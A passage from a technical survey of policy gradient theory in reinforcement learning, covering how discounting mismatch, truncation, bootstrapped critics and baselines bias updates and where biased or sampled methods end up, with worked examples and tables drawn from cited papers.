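where |S| is the number of states, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and L_d limits how fast the expected number of visits to any state can change with θ. The proof only needs L_d to be finite. Its estimate multiplies by the number of states times the number of actions at every step, so even with two of each it passes a million after ten steps. The bound is useful for how the bias shrinks as γ approaches 1, but not for how large it is at a given γ.

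That is enough for the convergence result described earlier, that the gradient of the undiscounted return tends to zero if 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size.

Nota's conclusion describes this as a guarantee of "convergence to the optimal policy", and the introduction refers to a locally optimal one. The theorem proves neither, because a stationary point can be the worst policy available, as it was for the agent rewarded for making two matching choices. Raising γ removes the bias from discounting, but the result is ordinary gradient ascent, which can still fail in other ways.

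### Experiments with the factor restored

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) tested whether the theoretically correct choices help in practice. They trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each batch of data can change the policy. Each result averages 30 runs.

When the goal was the undiscounted return, the unbiased choice was a critic with γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues tried five values from 0.95 to 1 and found that γ = 1 usually did worse than the lower values and was never the best. Discounting lowers variance, but they also found evidence of another reason for its advantage. They gave the critic extra sampled transitions to average over, which should reduce noise. This had roughly the expected effect with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 performance dropped significantly in four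 of six tasks. The critic had not trained on the extra states, so they concluded that it generalised less well when it had to predict further ahead.

A further experiment separated the two explanations by replacing discounting with a fixed horizon. The critic predicted the undiscounted reward over the next H steps, and H could be changed without shrinking the noise as γ does. An intermediate horizon usually worked best. But when the network always learned to predict all horizons up to 1,024 steps, and the agent used only the prediction for H, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in learning useful internal features for long predictions. The network may therefore approximate a discounted target more closely than an undiscounted one, even though the discounted target is biased.

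Restoring γᵗ in the policy update is correct when the goal is the discounted return. Zhang and colleagues called PPO with this change DisPPO and compared it with ordinary PPO on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. They scored both by discounted return, yet ordinary PPO did better in 8 combinations.

They proposed that the network learns something useful about early steps from late ones. To test this, they built a third version, AuxPPO, with two policies on top of the same network layers. The policy that controlled the robot learned with the correct discount, and the other learned with each step given the leftover weight, 1 − γᵗ. Late steps could shape the shared layers this way without directly changing the policy that controlled the robot. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5.

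In a further experiment, the sign of every reward flipped once γᵗ fell below 0.05, so the late steps rewarded behaviour that had earlier been penalised, and vice versa. With γ = 0.95 this happens after 59 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000. The late steps barely affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gives them full weight. It performed much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. Dropping the discount factor therefore relies on late steps calling for much the same behaviour as early ones, as they mostly do in running and walking.

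Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at what happens when a network confuses two states that need different actions. In the simplest form of their example, the agent must take the first action at the start and the second action in the state that follows, and it then earns 1. It can't tell the states apart, so it takes the first action with the same probability p in both. The discounted return is γp(1 − p), and the best p is 0.5 whatever the discount. The update without γᵗ gives the second state too much weight and stops at p = γ/(1 + γ):

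| γ | Final p | Loss compared with the best return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.28% |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.0025% |

Pan and colleagues call the resulting policy highly suboptimal. That is fair for low discount factors, but at 0.99, a common setting, the difference would be too small to notice.

They did find large differences in training. They used simulated robots with episodes of 200 steps, a plain gradient optimiser, and observed returns instead of a critic, so that the missing factor was the only intended bias. Without γᵗ, training did much worse on two of five tasks, Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. On the other three, both versions soon got stuck at similar returns. Three common techniques nearly closed the gap:

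- lowering the learning rate,
- using RMSProp or Adam, optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter,
- penalising large changes in the policy.

Momentum alone hardly helped. The tests of single techniques used 20 random seeds, and the comparison across five tasks used 5.

In the example of the confused states, a smaller step changes how fast p reaches γ/(1 + γ) but not where it stops, so it's not obvious why these techniques should work. The damage in the experiments therefore probably came less from a shifted end point than from large steps in a wrong direction, which can ruin a policy before it gets near any end point. Pan and colleagues explain RMSProp's benefit similarly, crediting it with damping oscillations.

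### Where the best policy survives the bias

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that exact updates without γᵗ still bring the discounted return to its global maximum when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action. The result holds for any constant positive step size and covers softmax policies and policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

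As with tabular policies in off-policy learning, a wrong weight changes only how fast the policy improves in a state, provided the weight doesn't shrink toward zero too quickly. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues assume that an episode can begin in any nonterminal state. They also assume that every episode eventually ends or, in tasks without end, that every policy keeps visiting all states without falling into a fixed cycle. The example with states A and B doesn't meet the first condition because the agent always starts in A. If it learned early on to stop there, it could visit B too rarely to learn what B is worth.

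For softmax policies with a single best action in each state, they also calculated the speed. The remaining loss after t updates is about C/t, and the ratio of C without the factor to C with it is

(1/|S|) Σₛ d_γ(s)/d(s).

Here d_γ(s) and d(s) are the shares of state s under the best policy with and without discounting, and each set adds up to 1. If two states have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 with discounting and 0.6 and 0.4 without it, the ratio is 0.92, and the biased method ends up 8% closer to the optimum after the same large number of updates. If the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 with discounting and 0.2 and 0.8 without it, the ratio is 1.56, and the biased method ends up further away. The states with the smallest shares slow learning the most, so dropping the discount factor helps when it increases their shares.

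For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker result. They scale the true gradient so that the state weights add up to 1, and show that the scaled gradient differs from the biased update by at most a constant times 1 − γ. If the objective is smooth and the steps are small enough, the length of the scaled gradient repeatedly comes close to or below that bound. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound ten times smaller.

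The constant can be large, however. For tasks with episodes it is

2G|A|m²R_max/(1 − α)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, G limits how fast the action probabilities change with θ, and α is the largest chance that an episode is still running after m steps. Take two actions, rewards of at most 1, episodes that always end within 10 steps, and G = 0.5. The bound on the gradient's length at γ = 0.99 is then about 2, when the gradient itself can't be longer than 10. A policy could satisfy that guarantee and still be far from stationary.

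Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They trained small neural networks on two grid worlds and on Acrobot, a two-jointed arm that must swing its tip up to a target height, with 10 random seeds per setting. As γ approached 1, the biased and corrected versions generally behaved more alike. At lower discount factors the biased version often learned faster, though in one grid world the corrected version sometimes improved faster at first.

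## 2015 to 2026: how far persistent bias moves the end point

Truncation and bootstrapping bias the return estimates themselves, unlike omitting the discount factor. Longer training does not by itself reduce either bias. Much of the theory since 2015 therefore bounds how far a method with lasting bias can end up from a stationary point or from the best policy.

### Cutting the return short

In a task that never ends, a program has to stop adding up rewards at some step H. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, the part it leaves out is at most

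γᴴR_max + γᴴ⁺¹R_max + … = γᴴR_max/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, H = 500 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 0.0066 × 100 = 0.66, while the return can be as large as 100. Every 229 extra steps make the bound ten times smaller, so high accuracy doesn't require a very long horizon.

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*, note that the truncated gradient estimate is biased for the infinite return but unbiased for the expected return over the first H steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these two returns differ by at most 0.66 in this example, so a policy that is best over the first 500 steps has an infinite return at most 0.66 below the best possible.

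An agent can lose nearly that much. Suppose it can either take a reward of 0.1 immediately or start on a path that gives no reward for 500 steps and then 1 per step forever. The path's discounted return is 0.66, but its truncated return is 0, so the agent learns to take the 0.1.

A random horizon removes the bias. In the randomly stopped sum from Papini's notes, a run continues with probability γ at each step, so it reaches step t with probability γᵗ. Each undiscounted reward therefore counts as much on average as it does in the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, a fifth of the fixed horizon.

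Stopping the sum at random removes the bias but adds variance. If every reward is 1, the true return is 100 and the 500-step return is always 99.34. The randomly stopped sum averages 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5. A program would have to average about 23,000 random runs to reduce the typical error to 0.66, the error of the 500-step return.

Random stopping can also produce states with the correct discounted weights if the last state of each run is used. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, instead describe picking a state uniformly at random from the stopped run, which would favour early states. With γ = 0.9, the first step should have a weight of 0.10, but a uniform pick gives it 0.26.

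### Bootstrapping and the choice of λ

Bootstrapping after k steps gives the k-step return,

G⁽ᵏ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV̂(sₖ).

A small k relies mostly on the critic and a large k mostly on observed rewards. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, averages over every k. It gives the k-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and subtracts V̂(s₀). If the episode ends, the complete return receives all the remaining weight. The average simplifies to

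Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

With λ = 0, this is the one-step estimate. With λ = 1, it is the observed return minus a baseline.

The problem with states A and B shows the effect of λ. Stopping in A pays 0.65, and going is really worth 0.72, but the critic's one-step estimate for going is 0.42. Mixing it with the observed return gives:

| λ | Average estimate for going | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Average update favours |
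|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | Stopping |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.18 | 0.021 | 0.053 | Stopping |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.083 | 0.087 | Going |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | Going |

The most accurate estimate in the table, at λ = 0.4, still moves the policy in the wrong direction, because the average update has the right sign only if λ is above 0.77. The λ that minimises the error of a single estimate may therefore be a poor choice for learning.

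For longer episodes, let e(s) be the critic's error in state s, its estimate minus the true value. On average, the GAE estimate differs from the true advantage by

−e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)E[e(s₁) + γλe(s₂) + (γλ)²e(s₃) + …].

The first term acts as a baseline, so it adds no bias to the gradient. The weights on the later errors add up to γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the finite-horizon version of this sum to bound how much critic error reaches the policy update.

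The sum falls slowly as λ rises and reaches zero only at λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.99 at λ = 0, 0.83 at λ = 0.95, and 0.50 at λ = 0.99. These figures are a worst case, because an error in a later state biases the gradient only if the agent's first action affects the chance of reaching that state, and this effect often weakens after a few steps. Raising λ shifts weight towards those later errors, so the actual bias may fall faster than the sum.

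### A constant bias on a simple hill

Near a maximum at θ*, many objectives look like

J(θ) = J* − (μ/2)(θ − θ*)²,

where μ is the curvature. The true slope is −μ(θ − θ*). If every estimate of it is too high by b on average, the updates settle where the estimated slope is zero, which is at θ* + b/μ. The policy there loses b²/(2μ). With μ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the parameter ends up 0.2 from the best value, and the loss is 0.01.

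Averaging more samples per update doesn't help with this part of the loss. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and a single slope estimate has a variance of 1. The random errors then keep θ moving around its resting point, which adds a loss of its own:

| Samples averaged per update | Loss from noise | Loss from bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0256 | 0.0100 | 0.0356 |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 0.0100 | 0.0126 |
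| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0100 | 0.0103 |
| 10,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Smaller steps also reduce only the loss from noise. Halving b would cut the loss from bias to a quarter.

The same bias causes a larger loss when the objective is flatter, because the slope grows more slowly with distance from the peak. With μ = 0.05, the parameter moves by 2 and the loss is 0.1, ten times as much. Without curvature, the parameter may never settle. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) gives an example whose objective, rewritten for maximisation, peaks at 0 and has a slope of −1 everywhere above 1. If the slope estimate is always too high by 2, it is +1 in that region, so an agent that starts there moves away from the peak forever, whatever the step size.

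### Bias that shrinks with the gradient, and bias that stays

Ajalloeian and Stich extended the calculation to any smooth objective by splitting the bias into two parts:

‖bias‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ².

The part with m shrinks as the gradient does, and the part with ζ can persist. With m below 1, a small enough constant step size α and noise of variance σ², they prove that over T updates

average of ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2(J* − J(θ₀))/(αT(1 − m)) + αLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m),

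where L limits how fast the slope can change. More updates reduce the first term, and smaller steps reduce the second. Neither affects the third, which is the error floor. If ζ is zero, there is no floor, and the bias only slows the method down.

The floor can't be lowered without further assumptions, because Ajalloeian and Stich construct estimates whose resting point has a squared gradient of exactly ζ²/(1 − m). The agent that moves away forever is consistent with the theorem. Its squared gradient is always 1, below the floor of 4, so a bound on the gradient can hold while the objective gets steadily worse.

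To bound the loss itself, they add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition,

‖∇J‖² ≥ 2μ(J* − J),

which says that the gradient can be small only where the loss is small. The loss then falls to a floor of ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)), plus a term that shrinks with the step size. For m = 0 this is the loss on the simple hill, with ζ in place of b.

The size of the bias is a crude measure of harm, though. In the earlier choice between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, three errors in the value estimates have these effects:

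| Error | Average estimate of the gradient | m | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate 0.1 too low | ½∇J | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Both estimates doubled | 2∇J | 1 | 1.0 |
| First estimate 0.3 too low | −½∇J | 2.25 | 0.8 |

With ζ = 0, the theorem covers only the first row. It leaves out the second, even though doubling the gradient has the same effect as doubling the step size.

Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, replace the limit on size with one on direction. For an estimate g, they require

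∇J·E[g] ≥ k‖∇J‖² − c

for some positive k and some c of at least zero. This resembles the uphill condition of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, with c as an allowance for lasting bias. Doubling both estimates satisfies it with k = 2 and c = 0. So does an error at right angles to the gradient: if the gradient is (1, 0) and the average estimate is (1, 3), the bias is three times as long as the gradient, but k is still 1. The agent wanders sideways as it climbs.

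A second condition limits the average squared length of the estimate, which in turn limits the step size. If the average estimate always had this 3-to-1 shape and there were no noise, the steps could be at most a tenth as long as with the exact gradient. Demidovich and colleagues prove that their pair of conditions is the weakest of nine in use for such methods. The floors are c/k for the squared gradient and c/(μk) for the loss under the PL condition. For estimates covered by Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem, the general conversion gives the same gradient floor as the theorem and a loss floor twice as high.

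### Limits as functions of the bias

These bounds are for a constant step size. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, let the steps shrink to zero, so that the noise averages out, and studied where the parameters end up. Let η be the size of the bias in the long run. Their sharpest result requires a real-analytic objective, one that matches its own power series around every point, and parameters that stay within a bounded region. Then there are constants C and r, with r between 0 and 1, such that in the long run

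- the length of the gradient is at most C√η,
- J is within Cη of its value at some stationary point,
- θ is within Cηʳ of a stationary point.

A bias 100 times smaller therefore makes the bound on J 100 times smaller and the bound on the gradient 10 times smaller. On the simple hill, the gradient shrinks faster, in proportion to η. The general rates are slower because they also cover objectives with flatter tops.

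The objective J = −θ⁴ has a slope of −4θ³. A constant bias of 0.004 in the slope estimate moves the resting point from 0 to 0.1, and a bias a thousand times smaller still moves it to 0.01. The exponent r is 1/3 here. The loss is only θ⁴, or 0.0001 in the first case, so a parameter can be fairly far from its best value while barely reducing J.

The constants depend on the shape of the objective and are rarely known, so the theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not its size. For less smooth objectives, the rates can become useless. If an objective has d parameters and is differentiable p times, where p is greater than d, the bound on the gradient is proportional to η raised to the power (p − d)/(2(p − 1)). With 1,000 parameters and 1,001 derivatives, that power is 0.0005, so reducing the bias η from 1 to 0.0001 lowers the bound by less than 1%.

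Tadić and Doucet applied the theorem to a form of GPOMDP that updates the policy after every step. The bias of its gradient estimate is proportional to 1 − β, where β is the discount on past scores. (They write it as λ, but it isn't the λ of GAE.) Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound on J ten times smaller and the bound on the gradient about three times smaller. They say nobody had previously proved that this algorithm's error vanishes as β approaches 1. Their bounds are on upper limits, so the gradient must eventually stay small. Under Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor-critic theorem, it could repeatedly grow again.

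The theorem requires a bounded region, which excludes some important cases. In the example with delayed rewards, GPOMDP with β = 0.9 learned the worse action and its parameter grew without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply. The second bound refers to "some stationary point", which can also be a bad one.

### Getting away from saddle points

One kind of bad stationary point is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but J curves upward in at least one direction. Mu and Klabjan proved that biased policy gradient methods can still leave such points and reach an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is small and J has almost no upward curvature in any direction.

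The escape depends on sampling noise, as in the example of the agent that earned 1 for making two matching choices. At p = 0.5 its exact gradient is zero, even though its policy is the worst available. An agent that learns from samples moves away from this point, because earning 1 raises p after two lefts and lowers it after two rights. The exact gradient is then no longer zero, and following it moves p further from 0.5 and the return towards 1.

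The theorem requires that the noise at every saddle point have some component along an upward-curving direction, and that the bias be no larger than a constant times the step size. Truncation meets the bias requirement easily, since a horizon proportional to log(1/ε) is enough for accuracy ε. The guarantee holds with any chosen probability below 1, after a number of updates that grows roughly as ε⁻⁶·⁵.

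The requirement is far harder to meet for a critic. Mu and Klabjan's actor-critic trains its critic for about ε⁻⁸ steps before every policy update, and this is enough only because they assume the critic can represent the true values exactly. They leave to future work the case where the critic has an error that training can't remove.

### Actor-critic bounds after finitely many samples

The bounds for complete actor-critic algorithms differ in what they assume about that error. The first for a two-timescale method came from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*. Two later ones are in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) and *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026). Together with the papers already mentioned,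 they compare as follows:

| Work | Error the critic can't remove | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | Stays in the bound | Stationary point |
| Mu and Klabjan, 2024 | Assumed to be zero | Second-order stationary point |
| Kumar and colleagues, February 2026 | None, because the critic is a table | Optimal return |
| Hamza and Chen, May 2026 | None, because the critic is a table | Optimal return |
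| Panda and Bhatnagar, September 2026 | Stays in the bound | Distance to the best parameters, if J is strongly concave |
| Su and colleagues, October 2026 | Assumed to be zero | Stationary point |

None of the six proves that a critic with lasting error leads to a nearly optimal return, unless J is strongly concave.

Wu and colleagues study a critic that is linear in its features and learns by one-step temporal differences. Let ε_app be the largest root-mean-square error, over all policies, that such a critic has once it has finished learning. Apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest expected squared gradient over the first t updates is at most a constant times

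ε_app + t^(−2/5).

The second term combines the actor's progress, the noise and the critic's lag behind the changing policy. Wu and colleagues choose the step sizes so that all three shrink at the same rate. Halving this term takes about 5.7 times as many samples. The first term does not shrink with more samples. It bounds the gradient's squared length, so the length itself can remain as large as a multiple of √ε_app.

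A critic with a separate entry for every state and action avoids the first term. For such a critic and a softmax policy, Kumar and colleagues prove that the expected loss of return after k updates is at most a constant times 1/√k, and no algorithm can have a better rate. The method needs to store a number of past samples proportional to k, though they expect this storage to be unnecessary in practice. They also assume that the critic's average update always reduces its error sufficiently.

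Hamza and Chen reach the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under a much weaker assumption about exploration: some policy must be able to get from any state to any other. Their data come from a fixed policy that tries every action, and the actor uses natural policy gradient steps or moves towards the actions that the critic rates highest. With ω as the actor's step size, one update satisfies

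new loss ≤ (1 − ω(1 − γ)) × old loss + (2ω/(1 − γ)) × critic error,

plus a term that disappears as the target policy becomes greedy. Here both the loss and the critic error are the largest over all states and actions.

The critic error goes to zero in their setting. If it stayed at e instead, the two sides of the inequality would balance when the loss is 2e/(1 − γ)². That is 200 times the critic error with γ = 0.9 and 20,000 times with γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 gives a bound of 100, which is the largest return possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a worst case, but it explains why a critic that looks accurate may not guarantee anything about the policy.

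The rates can also be misleading. Hamza and Chen derive two sample counts. One is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ at γ = 0.99, and the other grows even faster as γ approaches 1. They think this dependence can probably be improved.

Panda and Bhatnagar bound the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, with high probability and for all times after a certain point. The bound in their main theorem includes a constant multiple of √ε_app. The simplified bound in the abstract omits this term, so the distance appears to vanish. The theorem also assumes that J is strongly concave, meaning it curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere in the allowed region. This assumption fails even for a single choice between two actions, because the expected reward under a softmax policy curves upward wherever the better action has a probability below 0.5.

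The experiments used CartPole, FrozenLake and Blackjack, three standard test problems. The best parameters weren't known, so they were estimated by averaging the results of long runs of the same algorithm with several random seeds. The distance to this average fell steadily in all three problems. This shows that the runs settle near a common point, but any bias in the algorithm would also shift the average, so the experiments couldn't detect it.

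For PPO, Su and colleagues find error terms that remain even when the critic can represent the true values. One comes from reusing a finite batch of data, and two grow with how far the policy moves before the agent collects new data. Setting λ = 1 removes the critic's contribution to the error but not these terms. They shrink with larger batches and smaller policy changes, and on a suitable schedule the overall bound falls as T^(−2/5), the same rate as in Wu and colleagues' result. Unlike most PPO programs, the analysed algorithm keeps the outer discount factor γᵗ and doesn't normalise advantages.

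### From a small gradient to a small loss

Most of these guarantees concern the gradient, while a user cares about the return. For softmax policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, Kumar and colleagues connect the two with a lemma from earlier work by Mei and colleagues:

J* − J ≤ √S × (C/c) × ‖∇J‖.

S is the number of states. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the current policy does. The last quantity, c, is the smallest probability that the current policy gives to the best action in any state. This type of result is called gradient domination.

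The policies for states A and B that had similar gradients but very different returns show how much depends on C and c. (Stopping in A pays nothing here.)

| Probability of going in A and in B | C | c | Length of gradient | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.0125 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0088 | 125 | 0.891 |

The lemma's bound is almost exact for the first policy. For the second, it is uninformative, because it is above 0.9 and the loss can't exceed 0.9. Under that policy, the agent rarely goes when it is in A, which makes c small. It therefore rarely reaches B, which makes C large. C stays bounded if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, so starting some episodes in B would bound it.

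Gradient domination of this kind is weaker than the PL condition, because it bounds the loss by the gradient's length and not by its square. In the choice between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, where p is the probability of choosing the better action, the gradient is 0.2p(1 − p) and the loss is 0.2(1 − p), so the loss is the gradient divided by p. As p approaches 1, the squared gradient becomes negligible compared with the loss, and no fixed μ satisfies the PL condition. Loss floors that rely on the PL condition therefore don't apply to this problem.

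Keeping c away from zero is harder for a biased method. Kumar and colleagues point out that starting with all parameters at zero or keeping them bounded can do this, and that c also stays positive as the policy approaches an optimal one. But lasting bias may prevent the policy from approaching an optimal one. For the agent that learned from the faulty critic always to take 0.65, c and the gradient both tend to zero while the loss stays at 0.25. A bound on the gradient therefore gives a useful bound on the loss only if one can also show that the biased updates never drive the probability of the best action in any state towards zero.

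## 2020 to 2026: unbiased estimates that still end in a suboptimal policy

Persistent bias can keep a policy gradient method from reaching the best policy, but unbiased estimates do not guarantee reaching it either. Even exact gradient ascent can end in a suboptimal policy if the policy has too few parameters. Unbiased estimates from sampled actions can lead to a suboptimal policy even when the policy has enough parameters, because each update changes which actions the agent samples next.

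### What exact gradients achieve

Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent reaches the best policy when a softmax policy has a separate parameter for every state and action and an episode can start in any state. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the speed for problems with one state and rewards between 0 and 1. With a suitable step size, the loss after t updates is at most

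5/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. In the long run the loss can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

This guarantee is weak when the constant c is small. With ten actions and a uniform starting policy, c is at least 0.1 and the bound is 500/t. But c can shrink exponentially as the number of states grows.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, another gives 0, and the agent chooses the better one with probability p = σ(θ). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0. With a step size of 1, an agent that starts at p = 0.001 needs about 1,000 updates to reach 0.5, and one that starts at 0.0001 needs about 10,000. The natural policy gradient divides the slope by p(1 − p), so θ rises by 1 at every update, and the same two agents need 7 and 10 updates. The natural gradient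 is also faster as p approaches 1, where its loss shrinks exponentially.

### Policies with fewer parameters than actions

With fewer parameters, changing the probability of one action also changes the others, and exact gradient ascent can get stuck. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, give examples with one state, two parameters and four actions that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has a preference that depends linearly on the parameters, and softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. The examples differ only in which action has which preference:

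| Preferences of the actions paying 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Error of the best linear fit to the rewards | Softmax gradient ends at | Natural gradient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2θ₂, −θ₁, θ₂, 2θ₁ | 14.2 | 9 | 9 |
| −2θ₂, θ₂, −θ₁, 2θ₁ | 14.3 | 8 | 9 |
| −θ₁, −2θ₂, θ₂, 2θ₁ | 14.6 | 9 | 8 |

All runs started at θ = (6, 8). In the second example, this makes the action with a reward of 6 the most likely. The gradient then shifts probability to the action with a reward of 8 by raising θ₂, which makes the best action even less likely. θ₂ would have to become negative for the policy to reach the best action. At θ₂ = 0 the expected reward is at most about 7.66, whatever θ₁ is. Small exact steps never lower the expected reward, so once it is above 7.66 with θ₂ positive, θ₂ can't become negative.

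The fitting error is similar in all three examples, so it doesn't predict which method fails. It is also much larger than 3, the largest loss any policy could have, so a bound that adds this error to the loss gives no useful information here.

What matters is how the actions are ranked, and the two methods have different requirements. The natural gradient reaches the optimum from every starting point if and only if the least-squares fit to the rewards gives the best action the highest value. In the third example the fitted values are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so the second action wins. For the softmax gradient, Mei and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum under two conditions:

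- Some choice of θ puts all the preferences in the same order as the rewards.
- Each action's feature vector (the coefficients of θ in its preference) has a larger inner product with itself than with any other action's vector.

The second example fails the first condition. Ranking the first action above the second requires θ₂ < 0, and ranking the third above the fourth requires θ₁ < 0, but together these put the third action above the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the softmax gradient also reached the optimum in a six-action example that violates the first one. A perfect fit is not enough by itself either. Mei and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the features represent the rewards exactly, but the softmax gradient fails from one starting point because the second condition doesn't hold.

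These ordering results cover a single state and exact gradients. For continuous states and actions, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves that softmax policies with linear preferences converge exponentially fast. The objective includes an entropy bonus, and the features must be able to represent the action values of that objective up to a baseline.

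### A wrong choice that reinforces itself

Sampling can cause failure even when the policy has all the parameters it needs. Chung and colleagues study a choice between an arm that always pays 1 and an arm that always pays 0. (Problems with a single state are called bandits, and their actions are called arms.) The agent again chooses the better arm with probability p = σ(θ). After each choice, Chung and colleagues estimate the natural gradient as

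- (1 − b)/p if the agent chose the better arm,
- b/(1 − p) if it chose the worse one,

where b is a constant baseline. The average is (1 − b) + b = 1, the exact natural gradient, for every b.

With b = −1, both arms do better than the baseline, so choosing either one makes it more likely. The following table shows what happens if an agent with a step size of 0.5 starts at p = 0.5 and keeps choosing the worse arm:

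| Wrong choices so far | p | Next change in θ if right | Next change in θ if wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +2.0 | −1.00 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | +3.7 | −0.68 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.16 | +6.4 | −0.59 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +10.7 | −0.55 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 0.003 | +365 | −0.50 | +0.5 |

After ten wrong choices, one right choice would raise θ by 365, but the chance of making it is 1 in 365. The average update is still correct, but it depends on that choice, which may never happen.

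The probability of choosing the worse arm forever is the product of (1 − p) over all steps. Each wrong choice lowers θ by at least 0.5, so p shrinks at least exponentially. The values of p then have a finite sum, which keeps the infinite product above zero. The probability is about 0.24 in this example and would be about 0.002 with a step size of 0.1. The expected value of θ rises by the step size at every update, even though θ goes to minus infinity in some runs.

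Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, with b = −1 and 200 steps per run. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended at the worse arm.

The standard convergence theorem doesn't apply because it requires the estimate's expected squared error to be bounded. Here the variance is (1 − p − b)²/(p(1 − p)), which grows without bound as p approaches 0 or 1, unless b is 1 − p.

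The ordinary gradient avoids the trap because it multiplies both estimates by p(1 − p). With b = −1 and a step size of α, a wrong choice then lowers θ by only αp. This decrease shrinks with p, and after t wrong choices in a row p is roughly 1/(αt). The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the agent chooses the better arm again with probability 1. Chung and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the better arm. In their experiments, however, a negative baseline could leave the policy stuck near the worse arm for a long time.

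### Baselines with the same variance and different outcomes

A baseline does not change the average update, but it can affect whether the natural gradient gets stuck on a suboptimal policy. In the two-armed problem, with any constant baseline b between 0 and 1, the update raises θ whichever arm is pulled, so the agent always ends at the better arm.

Variance doesn't fully explain the difference. The minimum-variance baseline in this problem is 1 − p, and adding ε to it gives the same variance as subtracting ε. Chung and colleagues prove that the outcomes differ once the shift is large enough. If the added ε is above 1, θ eventually exceeds any given level, though it may fall back. If ε is below −1, the agent can choose the worse arm forever. If ε is between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the better arm.

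With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. Suppose the arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent starts by choosing each with equal probability. The baseline is about 0.57, which is below the second arm's reward, so choosing that arm makes it more likely to be chosen again. If the agent keeps choosing it, the baseline falls toward 0.5, and each choice raises the arm's parameter by at least a fixed amount. The agent can therefore choose this arm forever, as in the two-armed problem.

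A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives higher variance but prevents this. Only the best arm's reward exceeds the baseline, so choosing that arm raises its probability, while choosing either of the others lowers the chosen arm's probability. The best arm therefore becomes more likely at every step, and Chung and colleagues prove that the agent converges to it with probability 1. But setting such a baseline requires knowing roughly what rewards the two best arms give.

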